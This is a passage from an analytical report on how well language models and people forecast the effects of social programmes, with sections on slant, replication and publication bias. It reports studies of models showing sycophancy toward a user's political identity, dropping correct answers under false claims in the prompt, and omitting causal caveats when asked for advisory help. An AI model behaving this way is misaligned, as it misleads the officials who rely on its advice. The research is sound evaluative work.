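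Experts forecast the size of the scores more accurately than laypeople, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers all ranked them as well as the experts did, with an average correlation of about 0.4 between an individual's ranking and the true one. Averaging the online workers' forecasts produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average. Many of the online workers misjudged the general level of scores, which made all their forecasts too high or too low but didn't change the order. A good ranking is enough for an official choosing between reminder letters that cost the same, but deciding whether to pay for a training course requires knowing the size of the effect.

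Real policies may be harder to rank than treatments that differ by a paragraph of instructions, because policies differ in more ways. Evans and colleagues collected pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, then checked how often forecasters had favoured the better one. They found that some ways of combining the forecasts beat guessing, but they describe performance on certain forecasting tasks as weak to moderate.

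Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. In posts about the paper, Vivalt (2025) notes that most earlier research found otherwise, and attributes the result to overconfident forecasters, whom the platform can follow from one survey to the next. If some people are confident about everything, their confidence on a particular question is weak evidence that they are right. Someone who is usually hesitant but sure about one programme might still deserve more weight on that programme. DellaVigna and Pope found that more confident PhD students, MBA students and online workers were more accurate, at least in forecasting the size of the scores.

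People who consider themselves experts may also be harder to correct. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, researchers tested whether recorded phone messages from politicians changed voters' opinions of them and of the government. Some messages included a question that voters could answer on their keypads. Neither a pilot with 1,200 households nor the main trial found an effect. The researchers also recruited 280 forecasters, mostly political scientists, and paid the most accurate ones. The average forecasts were often more than five times as large as the measured effects. That ratio exaggerates the error somewhat, because the measured effects were close to zero. But the forecasters were also off by about 25 percentage points on both the share of people who would answer the phone and the share who would answer the question.

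When the forecasters learned that the pilot had found no effect, those who didn't claim expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts. The self-declared experts did not lower theirs in the same way. They may have assumed that the researchers had improved the programme after the pilot. That would be reasonable, but the main trial proved them wrong. A related study, *How Do Policymakers Update*, found that policymakers, practitioners and researchers all responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid little attention to how precise an estimate was.

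Past accuracy is a better basis for choosing forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope used people's accuracy on one simple payment treatment, along with their effort and confidence, to predict how well they would forecast the other treatments. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students picked this way beat the academic experts by 15%. On the prediction platform, people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, and a paid panel of regular forecasters did better than other users. Having made many forecasts did not help. DellaVigna and Vivalt now recommend giving more weight to people with good records and shrinking the combined forecast to offset the shared optimism.

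Experience of running trials may reduce forecasters' optimism, but it doesn't remove it. Among the forecasters of the nudge-unit trials, those who had run more than five such trials still overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points, when the average effect was 1.6. They appeared less optimistic than forecasters who had never run one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Models and people on the same experiments

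Most officials will compare a model with one or two advisers, whereas researchers usually compare it with the average of a crowd, which is much harder to beat. *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results From a Complex Behavioural Science* combined the forecasts of 119 experts to get the correlation of 0.87 that GPT-4 slightly exceeded. If those experts were like the ones in the key-pressing experiment, nearly all of them would have been less accurate than their average, and GPT-4 would have outperformed almost any one of them at predicting which effects would be larger. But GPT-4's figure also came from combined forecasts, so a single answer from the model might have been less accurate. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive, GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts, which are a similarly hard standard.

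People's forecasts of effect sizes in field trials tend to be too high, while the newest models' direct forecasts exaggerate differences only slightly. But we have no human forecasts for the papers in Vivalt's sample, so we don't know whether people would have overestimated those effects.

In a second experiment with GPT-4, university participants made significantly more accurate forecasts when they could question a GPT-4 chatbot. If the chatbot was the better forecaster, they could have improved just by copying it. To find out whether the participants contributed anything, researchers would have to check whether the assisted forecasts were also more accurate than the chatbot's own.

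Combining human forecasts with a model's could plausibly reduce error. If a model and a group of people have equally large errors and the correlation between those errors is *r*, the average of the two forecasts has (1 + *r*)/2 times the mean squared error of either alone. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 25%, and identical errors would leave it unchanged. In the archive that Ashokkumar and colleagues built, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The gain may be smaller with newer models. If the people are much less accurate than the model, giving their forecasts equal weight could make the result worse than the model's forecast alone.

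Running the same model many times is not a good substitute for a crowd, because it makes nearly the same mistakes each time. Several different models would help more, unless similar training data led them all to make the same mistakes.

The prediction platform would suit a fairer test, because its forecasters answer before the results are known and a new survey typically attracts about 50 responses. Researchers could give a model the same survey and compare it with the typical forecaster, with averages of five forecasters, and with the whole group. They should also score the group after shrinking its forecasts, since its optimism is well known and easy to reduce. One recent survey asks about a leave policy that the travel company Trip.com is piloting until April 2027, so no current model could have seen the results.

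The comparison would also depend on how much information each forecaster gets. Vivalt's models read full registrations and analysis plans, while someone filling in a ten-minute survey sees a summary. If a model with the full plan beat people with the summary, the extra information might explain the difference. Testing the model separately with each version would show how much the information helped. But a busy official may never read a forty-page plan, so a model's ability to read it in seconds is a practical advantage.

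### What contests on world events add

There is far more evidence comparing models with people on questions about world events, such as who will win an election. Models have improved quickly on these questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models scored better than the general crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but clearly worse than a group of experts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, were still modestly ahead of the best model on the ForecastBench benchmark.

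The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models had probably closed the gap with superforecasters by July 2026. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objects that they made their forecasts in 2024 and have not competed since. The institute therefore has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with models answering newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

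Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer result is close to a tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so either team could really have been ahead by as much as 6 points. The answers could not have leaked to the bots, since nobody knew them when the contest began. Leakage is the main reason *AI forecasting in 2026* gives for doubting earlier claims of parity, which relied on questions that had already been settled.

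A team of all 274 bots in the contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten bots did, presumably because the weaker bots made similar mistakes, which averaging does not cancel out. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so a tie between teams does not mean that the best bot was as good as the best person.

These contests are only indirect evidence about policy advice, because forecasting an event is different from forecasting a causal effect. An experiment that Evans and colleagues describe shows the difference. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing no money, about $13 or about $94, and recorded how many the recipients tried to return.

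| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists would have scored perfectly in a contest that asked only what share of the $94 wallets would be returned. But they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 points, and the rate rose by 27. To forecast the effect, they also had to forecast the return rate for wallets without money, and that forecast was 30 points too high.

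The same applies to job training. Predicting that 62% of trainees will have jobs in two years is an event forecast, and someone who knows the local labour market could do it well. Whether the course helped depends on how many would have found jobs anyway, and a forecaster can't check that afterwards without a control group. Event forecasters can also get feedback on hundreds of questions a year, while an adviser on social programmes might wait several years for feedback on one. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems in forecasting contests are usually built for the task, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

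Some of the skill probably carries over. Good forecasters of both kinds start with what usually happens in similar cases, avoid overreacting to vivid details, and know how unsure to be.

Alexander says conditional questions are the next thing to test, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are closer to policy advice, but an accurate forecast can still mislead about a policy's effect. For example, states might be more likely to fund retraining when they expect mass layoffs. A forecaster could then correctly predict higher unemployment in the states that fund it, even if retraining reduces unemployment.

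## Tests on contested and surprising policy questions

Two models can have the same forecast error and still lead an official to different decisions. Suppose each misses the effect of every programme by 2 percentage points. One model's errors follow no pattern, while the other always overestimates government job schemes and underestimates tax cuts for employers. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but the second model will always make a job scheme look 4 points better relative to a tax cut than it really is.

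A forecast score also doesn't measure how a model behaves in conversation. The models in Vivalt's study read detailed registrations and plans, but a real official might mention that colleagues think a programme is useless, or paste in a correlation and ask for help arguing for more money. Researchers have therefore tested whether models lean towards one political side, whether they accept false claims in the prompt, and whether they admit that evidence is weak.

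### Which side the errors favour

The largest test of slant builds on *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,490 causal findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, a model is given the treatment, the outcome and a short description of the setting, and has to predict the sign of the effect, which can be an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or mixed. A language model extracted the findings and three others checked them. Three economics professors reviewed a sample and approved 86.6% of the findings in it that had passed those checks.

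Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, then looked for findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different signs. A typical example is the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment. Four models labelled each finding with the sign that each side would expect, and the paper used the majority label. The two sides' expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total.

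Twenty models then predicted the signs. The 13 closed models were right on 60.8% of the contested findings and 74.5% of the rest. The seven open models were right on 51.7% and 63.8%, respectively.

Much of this drop comes from cases where the evidence favoured neither the left nor the right. The evidence agreed with the pro-intervention view in 507 of the contested cases, with the pro-market view in 371, and with neither in 178. The reported averages imply that the closed models were right on about 69% of the first two groups combined, but on only about 21% of the third. In most of those 178 cases, the study had presumably found no significant effect or a mixed one. Models are poor at predicting such results in general. Across the tasks in *EconCausal*, they correctly identified 78% of increases but only 19% of non-significant effects. This is a serious weakness for advice on social programmes,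 because many of them achieve little.

To measure slant, Lee and colleagues used the 878 findings on which one side was right. Their first measure compares accuracy:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the evidence favours intervention − accuracy when it favours the market

The second looks only at the mistakes:

error direction = 100 × (pro-intervention errors − pro-market errors) ÷ all errors

A pro-intervention error is a wrong answer that matches what supporters of intervention would expect. If a model made 100 errors, 45 of them pro-intervention, 35 pro-market and 20 neither, its score would be +10.

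| Model | Accuracy, evidence favours intervention | Accuracy, evidence favours market | Accuracy gap (points) | Error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
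| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models, though a third Claude model, Haiku 4.5, had a gap of +12.8 points. With this many findings, one model's gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so Opus 4.6's −3.3 is weak evidence that it leans towards the market. The three exceptions did best on the findings where neither side was right. The reported figures imply that Opus 4.6 got nearly half of those right, compared with about one in twenty for GPT-4o mini. These three models may show less slant partly because they are more likely to answer that an effect is mixed or absent.

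The average gap was largest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, followed by welfare and redistribution, at 14.7. It was smaller in labour economics, the field closest to job training. In trade it was only 1.0 point, but that could easily be chance, since the average covers just 38 findings.

### Slant or a reasonable guess

A model with no political preference could still be more accurate on findings that favour intervention than on those that favour the market. The evidence favoured intervention in 57.7% of the 878 findings. Suppose a model reliably gets 45% of them right and answers the rest at random, choosing the pro-intervention sign 57.7% of the time to match its frequency in the literature. It will be right on 45 + 55 × 0.577, or about 77%, of the pro-intervention findings and 45 + 55 × 0.423, or about 68%, of the pro-market ones. The gap is 8.5 points, the same as the closed models' average.

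The models' answers fit this explanation fairly well. When they chose one of the two expected signs, they chose the pro-intervention one 59.5% of the time, barely more often than the evidence supported it.

The error-direction score is a better measure of slant, because a model that guessed in this way would score zero. The model would be more likely to get each finding that favours the market wrong, but there are fewer of those findings, so the two differences cancel out. The closed models' average of +2.3 amounts to six extra pro-intervention errors out of 270, both approximate figures. The open models' average of +7.3, or about 26 extra errors out of 350, is stronger evidence of a slant.

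Officials also see only the model's answer, so they need to know how often each kind of answer is right. The averages imply that on these 878 findings, pro-intervention answers were right roughly 78% of the time and pro-market answers roughly 71%. Discounting every pro-intervention answer because of the accuracy gap would therefore be a mistake.

This defence of the models assumes that the published record is reasonably accurate. If journals were more likely to publish results that favoured intervention, models would learn the same bias and the benchmark would give them higher scores for it. Randomized trials are also only one of the methods used to establish the benchmark's answers, and probably a minor one, since a third of the papers come from finance journals.

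The labels also have weaknesses. The models that assigned them could see each paper's title, which sometimes hints at the result. One economist accepted 94% of a sample of 126 labels and another accepted 98%, but accepting a proposed label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the pro-market findings were harder. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared equally difficult findings within the same field. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and it persisted under five rewordings of the prompt. But the gap would also persist in both checks if the models were guessing from the literature.

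Part of the gap seems to come from the text that models learn from, and part from later training. Two small Qwen models had gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points before they were trained as assistants, and 16.4 and 20.3 points afterwards. The most recent models in the study tended to have smaller gaps, but the study did not include GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026.

Vivalt's questions would allow a stricter test. Researchers could label the outcomes on which the two sides disagree, then check whether forecasts err in the pro-intervention direction on average. This would measure the size and direction of any slant, using results the models could not have learned from the literature.

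### Accurate answers and even-handed ones

Most research on political slant uses questions with no right answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left. It also asked the same questions while varying who appeared to be asking, and collected 30,990 responses in total. It attributes part of what such audits measure to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A left-leaning score is therefore poor evidence of what a model would tell a conservative official, and even weaker evidence of whether its forecasts are accurate.

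Another test checks whether a model treats two sides of an issue alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same request about paired topics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. A judge model rated whether the framing was equally fair to both sides and, separately, how helpful each answer was. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. For example, it wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

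Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be both balanced and helpful, which raised its balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. They needed to reward both because a model can look balanced by hedging every answer, or look helpful by agreeing with whatever each request implies.

Even-handedness and accuracy can conflict. If the evidence on two policies differs, an accurate summary will be more favorable to one of them, and a model that praised both equally would mislead readers. But a test of whether a model predicts the sign of an effect, like Lee and colleagues', misses the problems that Phan and colleagues look for. For example, a model could correctly forecast the effects of a job scheme and a tax cut but attach a paragraph of warnings to only one of them.

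Expert consensus is another possible source of right answers. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models' votes on policy proposals with expert opinion on five topics, including free trade and vaccination. This method works only where experts largely agree, so it can't be used for questions like whether government should pay for retraining.

Slanted answers matter more if people believe them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT talked people out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was less persuasive when people had first read a warning that it was biased against their party. A reputation for slant could therefore make a model less persuasive even when its answer is correct.

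### Findings that contradict common sense

A model could also do well on ordinary policy questions by repeating what most people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 well-known findings, classified by whether they match common expectations. The surprising ones include the findings that fines for late daycare pickup made parents late more often and that violent crime falls when violent films are released. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were right.

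The average combines two different kinds of question. Fourteen were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment, and the models got 98.7% of these right. But the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. A correct answer to the question about Job Corps, the training programme with essentially no impact, is therefore weak evidence that a model knows how the programme performed.

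The other 26 questions are more informative. They asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly, and the models were right 69.3% of the time. The table gives their accuracy under each prompt. Eight of the 26 findings were surprising, and the figures for the other 18 can be calculated from the overall averages that He reports.

| Prompt | Surprising findings (8) | Other findings (18) |
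|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Follow a set structure: mechanisms, confounders, prediction | 85% | 98% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 13.8 points on surprising findings, compared with 26.7 points on findings that people would expect. Yet averaged over all five prompts, accuracy was about the same on surprising findings (69%) and expected ones (68%). This is because the econometrician and "no effect" prompts reduced accuracy more on the expected findings, which offset the larger benefit from step-by-step thinking.

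He concludes that the models' initial responses bias their reasoning towards the intuitive answer. The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. Each question was about what would have happened *without* the policy, which reverses the answer. Daycare fines increased lateness, for example, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model could recall the finding correctly but fail to reverse it. That would explain why accuracy on unsurprising findings was only 73% with the plain question but almost perfect with step-by-step reasoning. On surprising findings, the same mistake can help, because a model that wrongly predicts that fines reduce lateness and fails to reverse its answer will be right by accident. Step-by-step reasoning removes these accidental successes along with the reversal errors, so accuracy rises less. Asking directly what the policy did would show which explanation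 is right.

Accuracy varied far more between models than between the two kinds of finding. GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time on the surprising directional questions, compared with 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.2% for GPT-4.1. Some language models can therefore get surprising results right. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts did little to correct the weaker models' errors, raising accuracy on these questions only from 69% to 72%.

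It is also unclear which findings count as surprising. The author classified them himself and, as a check, had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predict the 40 results. They got 63% to 65% right, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only eight directional findings were classified as surprising, so reclassifying one or two could change the comparison noticeably. The models were right only 39% of the time on the daycare fines and 38% on laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, so these two cases account for much of the error.

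All 40 findings were prominent enough to be in the models' training data, and He chose them for that reason. The test therefore measures whether models can use what they have probably read, while Vivalt's measures whether they can predict something new. Among these studies, He found no link between a study's citation count and the models' accuracy, but all of them are famous, so this is weak evidence about obscure ones.

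### False claims in the prompt

The last prompt in He's study imitated a common kind of pressure by telling the models that some analysts believed the policy had made no meaningful difference, and asking whether they agreed. Overall accuracy fell from 80.8% with the plain question to 57.1%. On the directional questions it fell from 72% to 34%, about the same as random guessing among three answers.

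This prompt always pushed the models towards an error on the directional questions, because "no significant change" was never the right answer. On the yes-or-no questions it pushed them towards the right answer, and their accuracy stayed almost perfect. Some willingness to reconsider is also reasonable when analysts disagree. An official would want a model to give colleagues' views some weight and then explain why the published evidence contradicts them.

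GPT-5.2 was swayed much less than the other models by the prompt that mentioned the sceptical analysts. It was right on 94.3% of directional questions across all five prompts, so it must have been right at least 71% of the time on this one, even if it made no mistakes on the other four. That means the other three models averaged at most about 22% on this prompt, which is worse than guessing.

The econometrician prompt had the same effect in a milder form, lowering accuracy on directional questions to 53%. Of the errors it produced, 65% were "no significant change". Telling a model that it is an expert seems to make it less likely to report an effect. That could only lower accuracy on this benchmark, but it might improve answers about social programmes that mostly fail.

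*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two other sources of pressure, the user's stated opinion and the user's political identity. When users reveal only their identity, the model has to guess what someone like them would think before it can agree with them. The study finds that models' political positions shift with what users disclose. An official who writes "as a Republican, I need to know whether this training programme works" has given no argument against the programme, so the forecast should stay the same.

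Misleading evidence can have more influence than an opinion. In one *EconCausal* task, Lee and colleagues showed models a finding from a related study before asking about the target study. With the correct finding, 19 models averaged 74.8% accuracy. When the researchers gave the finding a false sign without warning the models, average accuracy fell to 58.7%. Switching from one false sign to another changed the model's answer in 49% of cases.

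The models again varied greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 90.6% to 87.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 76.4% to 45.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognised some of the studies, since in a separate test it correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of 68 findings. Naming a paper did not predict whether a model got the sign right, though recall probes like this one can miss leakage.

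False findings can mislead people too. Three economists each answered ten questions with false findings attached and got 23% right, compared with 50% for the closed models on the same questions. The sample is tiny, and it is reasonable to believe a study that appears genuine. But the result suggests that adding a human reviewer would not protect an official from a false statistic if the reviewer saw it too.

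### Advice based on weak evidence

Sometimes the right response is to say that the evidence is not enough to answer a question. Suppose an official reports that participants' wages rose by 20% after a training course, and asks how to present this to a minister as a case for expanding the course. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the course, and a candid adviser would say so before helping with the presentation.

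Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models are less cautious about causal claims when asked for advice. Each of six scenarios described a correlation that could not establish cause and effect. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. An academic version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data in terms of causal relationships. An advisory version gave the same data and asked for help with a management decision.

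Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as another possible cause or the lack of a control group. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1. Each model gave 60 answers to each version. The last column comes from a second round, in which Okumura asked the model to reconsider its advisory answer "from the perspective of causal relationships".

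| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, advisory prompt | Cautious after the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

One sentence was enough to make the models identify the problems, but they rarely volunteered them when giving advice. A forecasting test would not detect this omission. When asked for intervals, most of the models in Vivalt's study gave ones of about the right width, but a model that can state its uncertainty on request may still leave it out of a briefing.

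The wording of the advisory prompts made a large difference. Of the 35 cautious advisory answers, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The other five assumed that the company would act and asked, for instance, how to explain the benefits effectively, and only one of their 200 answers was cautious. An official may get a more candid answer by asking "How should we judge this evidence?" than by asking for help with a proposal. Okumura noticed this pattern only after seeing the answers, and because only one scenario asked how to judge a decision, its subject matter could also explain the difference.

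The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both told the models to think about causation, so neither is a neutral comparison. The experiment therefore shows that models discuss causation when asked to and seldom do otherwise, which is less surprising than if the advisory setting itself had made them less cautious. An academic prompt that only asked for a summary of the data would help test whether the advisory setting has that effect. The limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer may also have cut off warnings at the end of some answers.

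All six scenarios concerned AI adoption in organizations, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Models might give more cautious answers about a medical treatment or a welfare programme, because their training data probably contains more warnings about weak evidence in those areas. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing Opus 4.7's scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were Opus 4.7's own advisory answers.

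The main gap is that every scenario had weak evidence. A model that attached "correlation is not causation" to everything would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless to an official holding the results of a good trial. In a better test, half of the prompts could report wages before and after a training course, and half could report the results of a lottery for places on it. A candid answer would warn about the first kind of evidence and accept the second. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark for questions about politics and elections, partly does this by comparing models' answers when the evidence is inconclusive with their answers to a standard version.

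A model that warns an official about weak evidence is more useful if it can also propose how to get better evidence. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) described policies from 744 published studies and asked models to design a study of each policy's effect, including the comparison groups, variables and statistical method. On the 74 studies published in 2025, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of any model working alone, 0.578 out of 1. Dividing the work among several specialised copies of GPT-5.1 raised the score to 0.665.

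GPT-5.1 scored 49.3% on the choice of method. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between places with and without the policy. A model that named this method every time would have matched 57% of the published choices. But a different choice is not always wrong, because researchers can often study the same policy in several valid ways.

The benchmark covers five methods, none of them randomized, because the policies had already taken effect. Its scores therefore don't show whether a model would recommend a lottery to an official who has more applicants than places and hasn't yet decided whom to admit.

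## Replication failures and what counts as ground truth

Even with random assignment, a trial's estimate contains some chance error. Over many trials, these errors would roughly cancel out if researchers reported every result, but not when researchers and journals favour the trials in which luck made the programme look good. A model checked against those trials can then score well by forecasting inflated effects.

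### How selection can double an effect

Suppose many teams test similar training courses whose true effect is 0.10 SD. Each trial has about 310 people in each of its two groups, which gives a standard error of 0.08 SD. The estimates will vary widely but average 0.10 SD. Now suppose journals publish only significant positive results, which here means estimates of at least 0.157 SD (1.96 standard errors above zero). Every published result then exaggerates the true effect by more than half. About 24% of the trials meet that threshold, and their estimates average about 0.20 SD.

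The average comes from the formula for a bell curve with its lower part cut off. If *d* is the true effect and *SE* the standard error,

average published effect = d + SE × φ(c) ÷ [1 − Φ(c)], where c = 1.96 − d/SE

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at *c*, and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of its area to the right of *c*. In the example, *c* is 0.71, the height is 0.310 and the share is 0.239. Their ratio is 1.30, so the average is 0.10 + 0.08 × 1.30, or 0.204.

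The table shows how three forecasts would score on the published trials, and how far each is from the truth.

| Forecast (SD) | MSE against published results | MSE after subtracting the squared standard error | Squared error against the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0367 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 | 0.0123 | 0.0059 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0015 | −0.0049 | 0.0100 |

The forecast of 0.20 is as far from the truth as a forecast of no effect, yet it looks almost perfect, and the correct forecast appears to have eight times its error. Vivalt's correction for sampling error doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from every row. It also assumes that chance errors average out to zero, whereas the errors in these published trials are all positive. The corrected error of the 0.20 forecast is negative, which would normally be a reason to suspect leakage, but selection can also produce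 a negative value when nothing has leaked.

If yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $15,000, the course adds $1,500 a year, but the model forecasts $3,000. An official who needs a gain of $2,000 to justify the cost would fund the course on the model's advice and lose money. Anyone who checked the advice against published results would conclude that the model was right.

Larger trials greatly reduce the problem. With about 2,200 people in each group, the standard error is 0.03 SD, 92% of the trials reach significance, and the average published effect is 0.105 SD.

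### Choices that researchers make before publication

Researchers also select results before journals see them. They may never write up a disappointing trial, or may report only the outcomes that improved. If a programme has no effect on any of twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The analysis also involves choices, such as which participants to exclude and which characteristics to adjust for. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested how much these choices matter. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently addressed the same question with the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result,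 although 74% reached the same conclusion.

That tolerance is about the same as GPT-6 Astra's median error on Vivalt's newest papers, so a different but reasonable analysis can move a result by more than a good model's typical error. Not all of the 100 papers were randomized trials, though, and a simple comparison of two randomly assigned groups leaves analysts fewer choices. A researcher who tries several analyses and keeps the most favourable one adds a bias that the reported standard error does not include.

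### What replications have found

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They posted their analysis plans in advance and recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Eleven of the 18 replications (61%) found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. On average, the new effects were 66% as large as the original ones.

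A replication can fail even when the original effect was real, if the true effect is smaller than the published one. If every true effect were 66% of the published one, replications of this size would succeed only about 57% of the time, close to the observed rate. In the training example, a replication with a 90% chance of detecting the published effect of 0.20 SD would have only a 37% chance of detecting the true effect of 0.10 SD. But smaller true effects probably do not fully explain the failures in economics, because four of the replications found effects close to zero.

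SCORE carried out a much larger set of replications, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). It tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49.3% of the findings replicated, 40.4% showed no significant effect and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, that is a drop from about 0.5 SD to 0.2 SD.

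The replication rate was 42.5% in economics and 63.1% in education, the two fields closest to job training. With only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many of the claims also came from surveys and other existing data, so the 49.3% is only a rough guide to randomized trials. Tyner and colleagues note that they would have expected some decline anyway, because they replicated only positive results. The same selection inflated the published effects in the training example. It matters here because positive results dominate the journals. In a sample of 200 papers, about 90% of all claims were statistically significant.

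The share of findings that replicate also depends on how replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the replication data, which makes the original result, possibly inflated, part of the evidence that it replicated. For scoring forecasts, the size of the new estimate is more useful than whether the replication was judged a success.

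### Nudges in journals and in government

Published effects shrink when trials are replicated, but replications rarely reveal how many trials went unpublished. Two of the largest government nudge units in the United States kept records of every trial they ran, which provides a way to find out. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. The nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

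| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Median people per treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect the median trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The figures on trial size come from a working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), who also looked for signs of selection. They took the most significant result in each journal paper and divided it by its standard error. More than four times as many papers had a ratio just above the significance threshold of 1.96 as just below it. The nudge units' records showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant results was only about a tenth as likely to be published in a journal as a trial with one. Correcting for this reduced the journals' average effect from 8.7 points to 3.2, but the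 corrected figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1.9.

The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government ones relied more on letters and emails.

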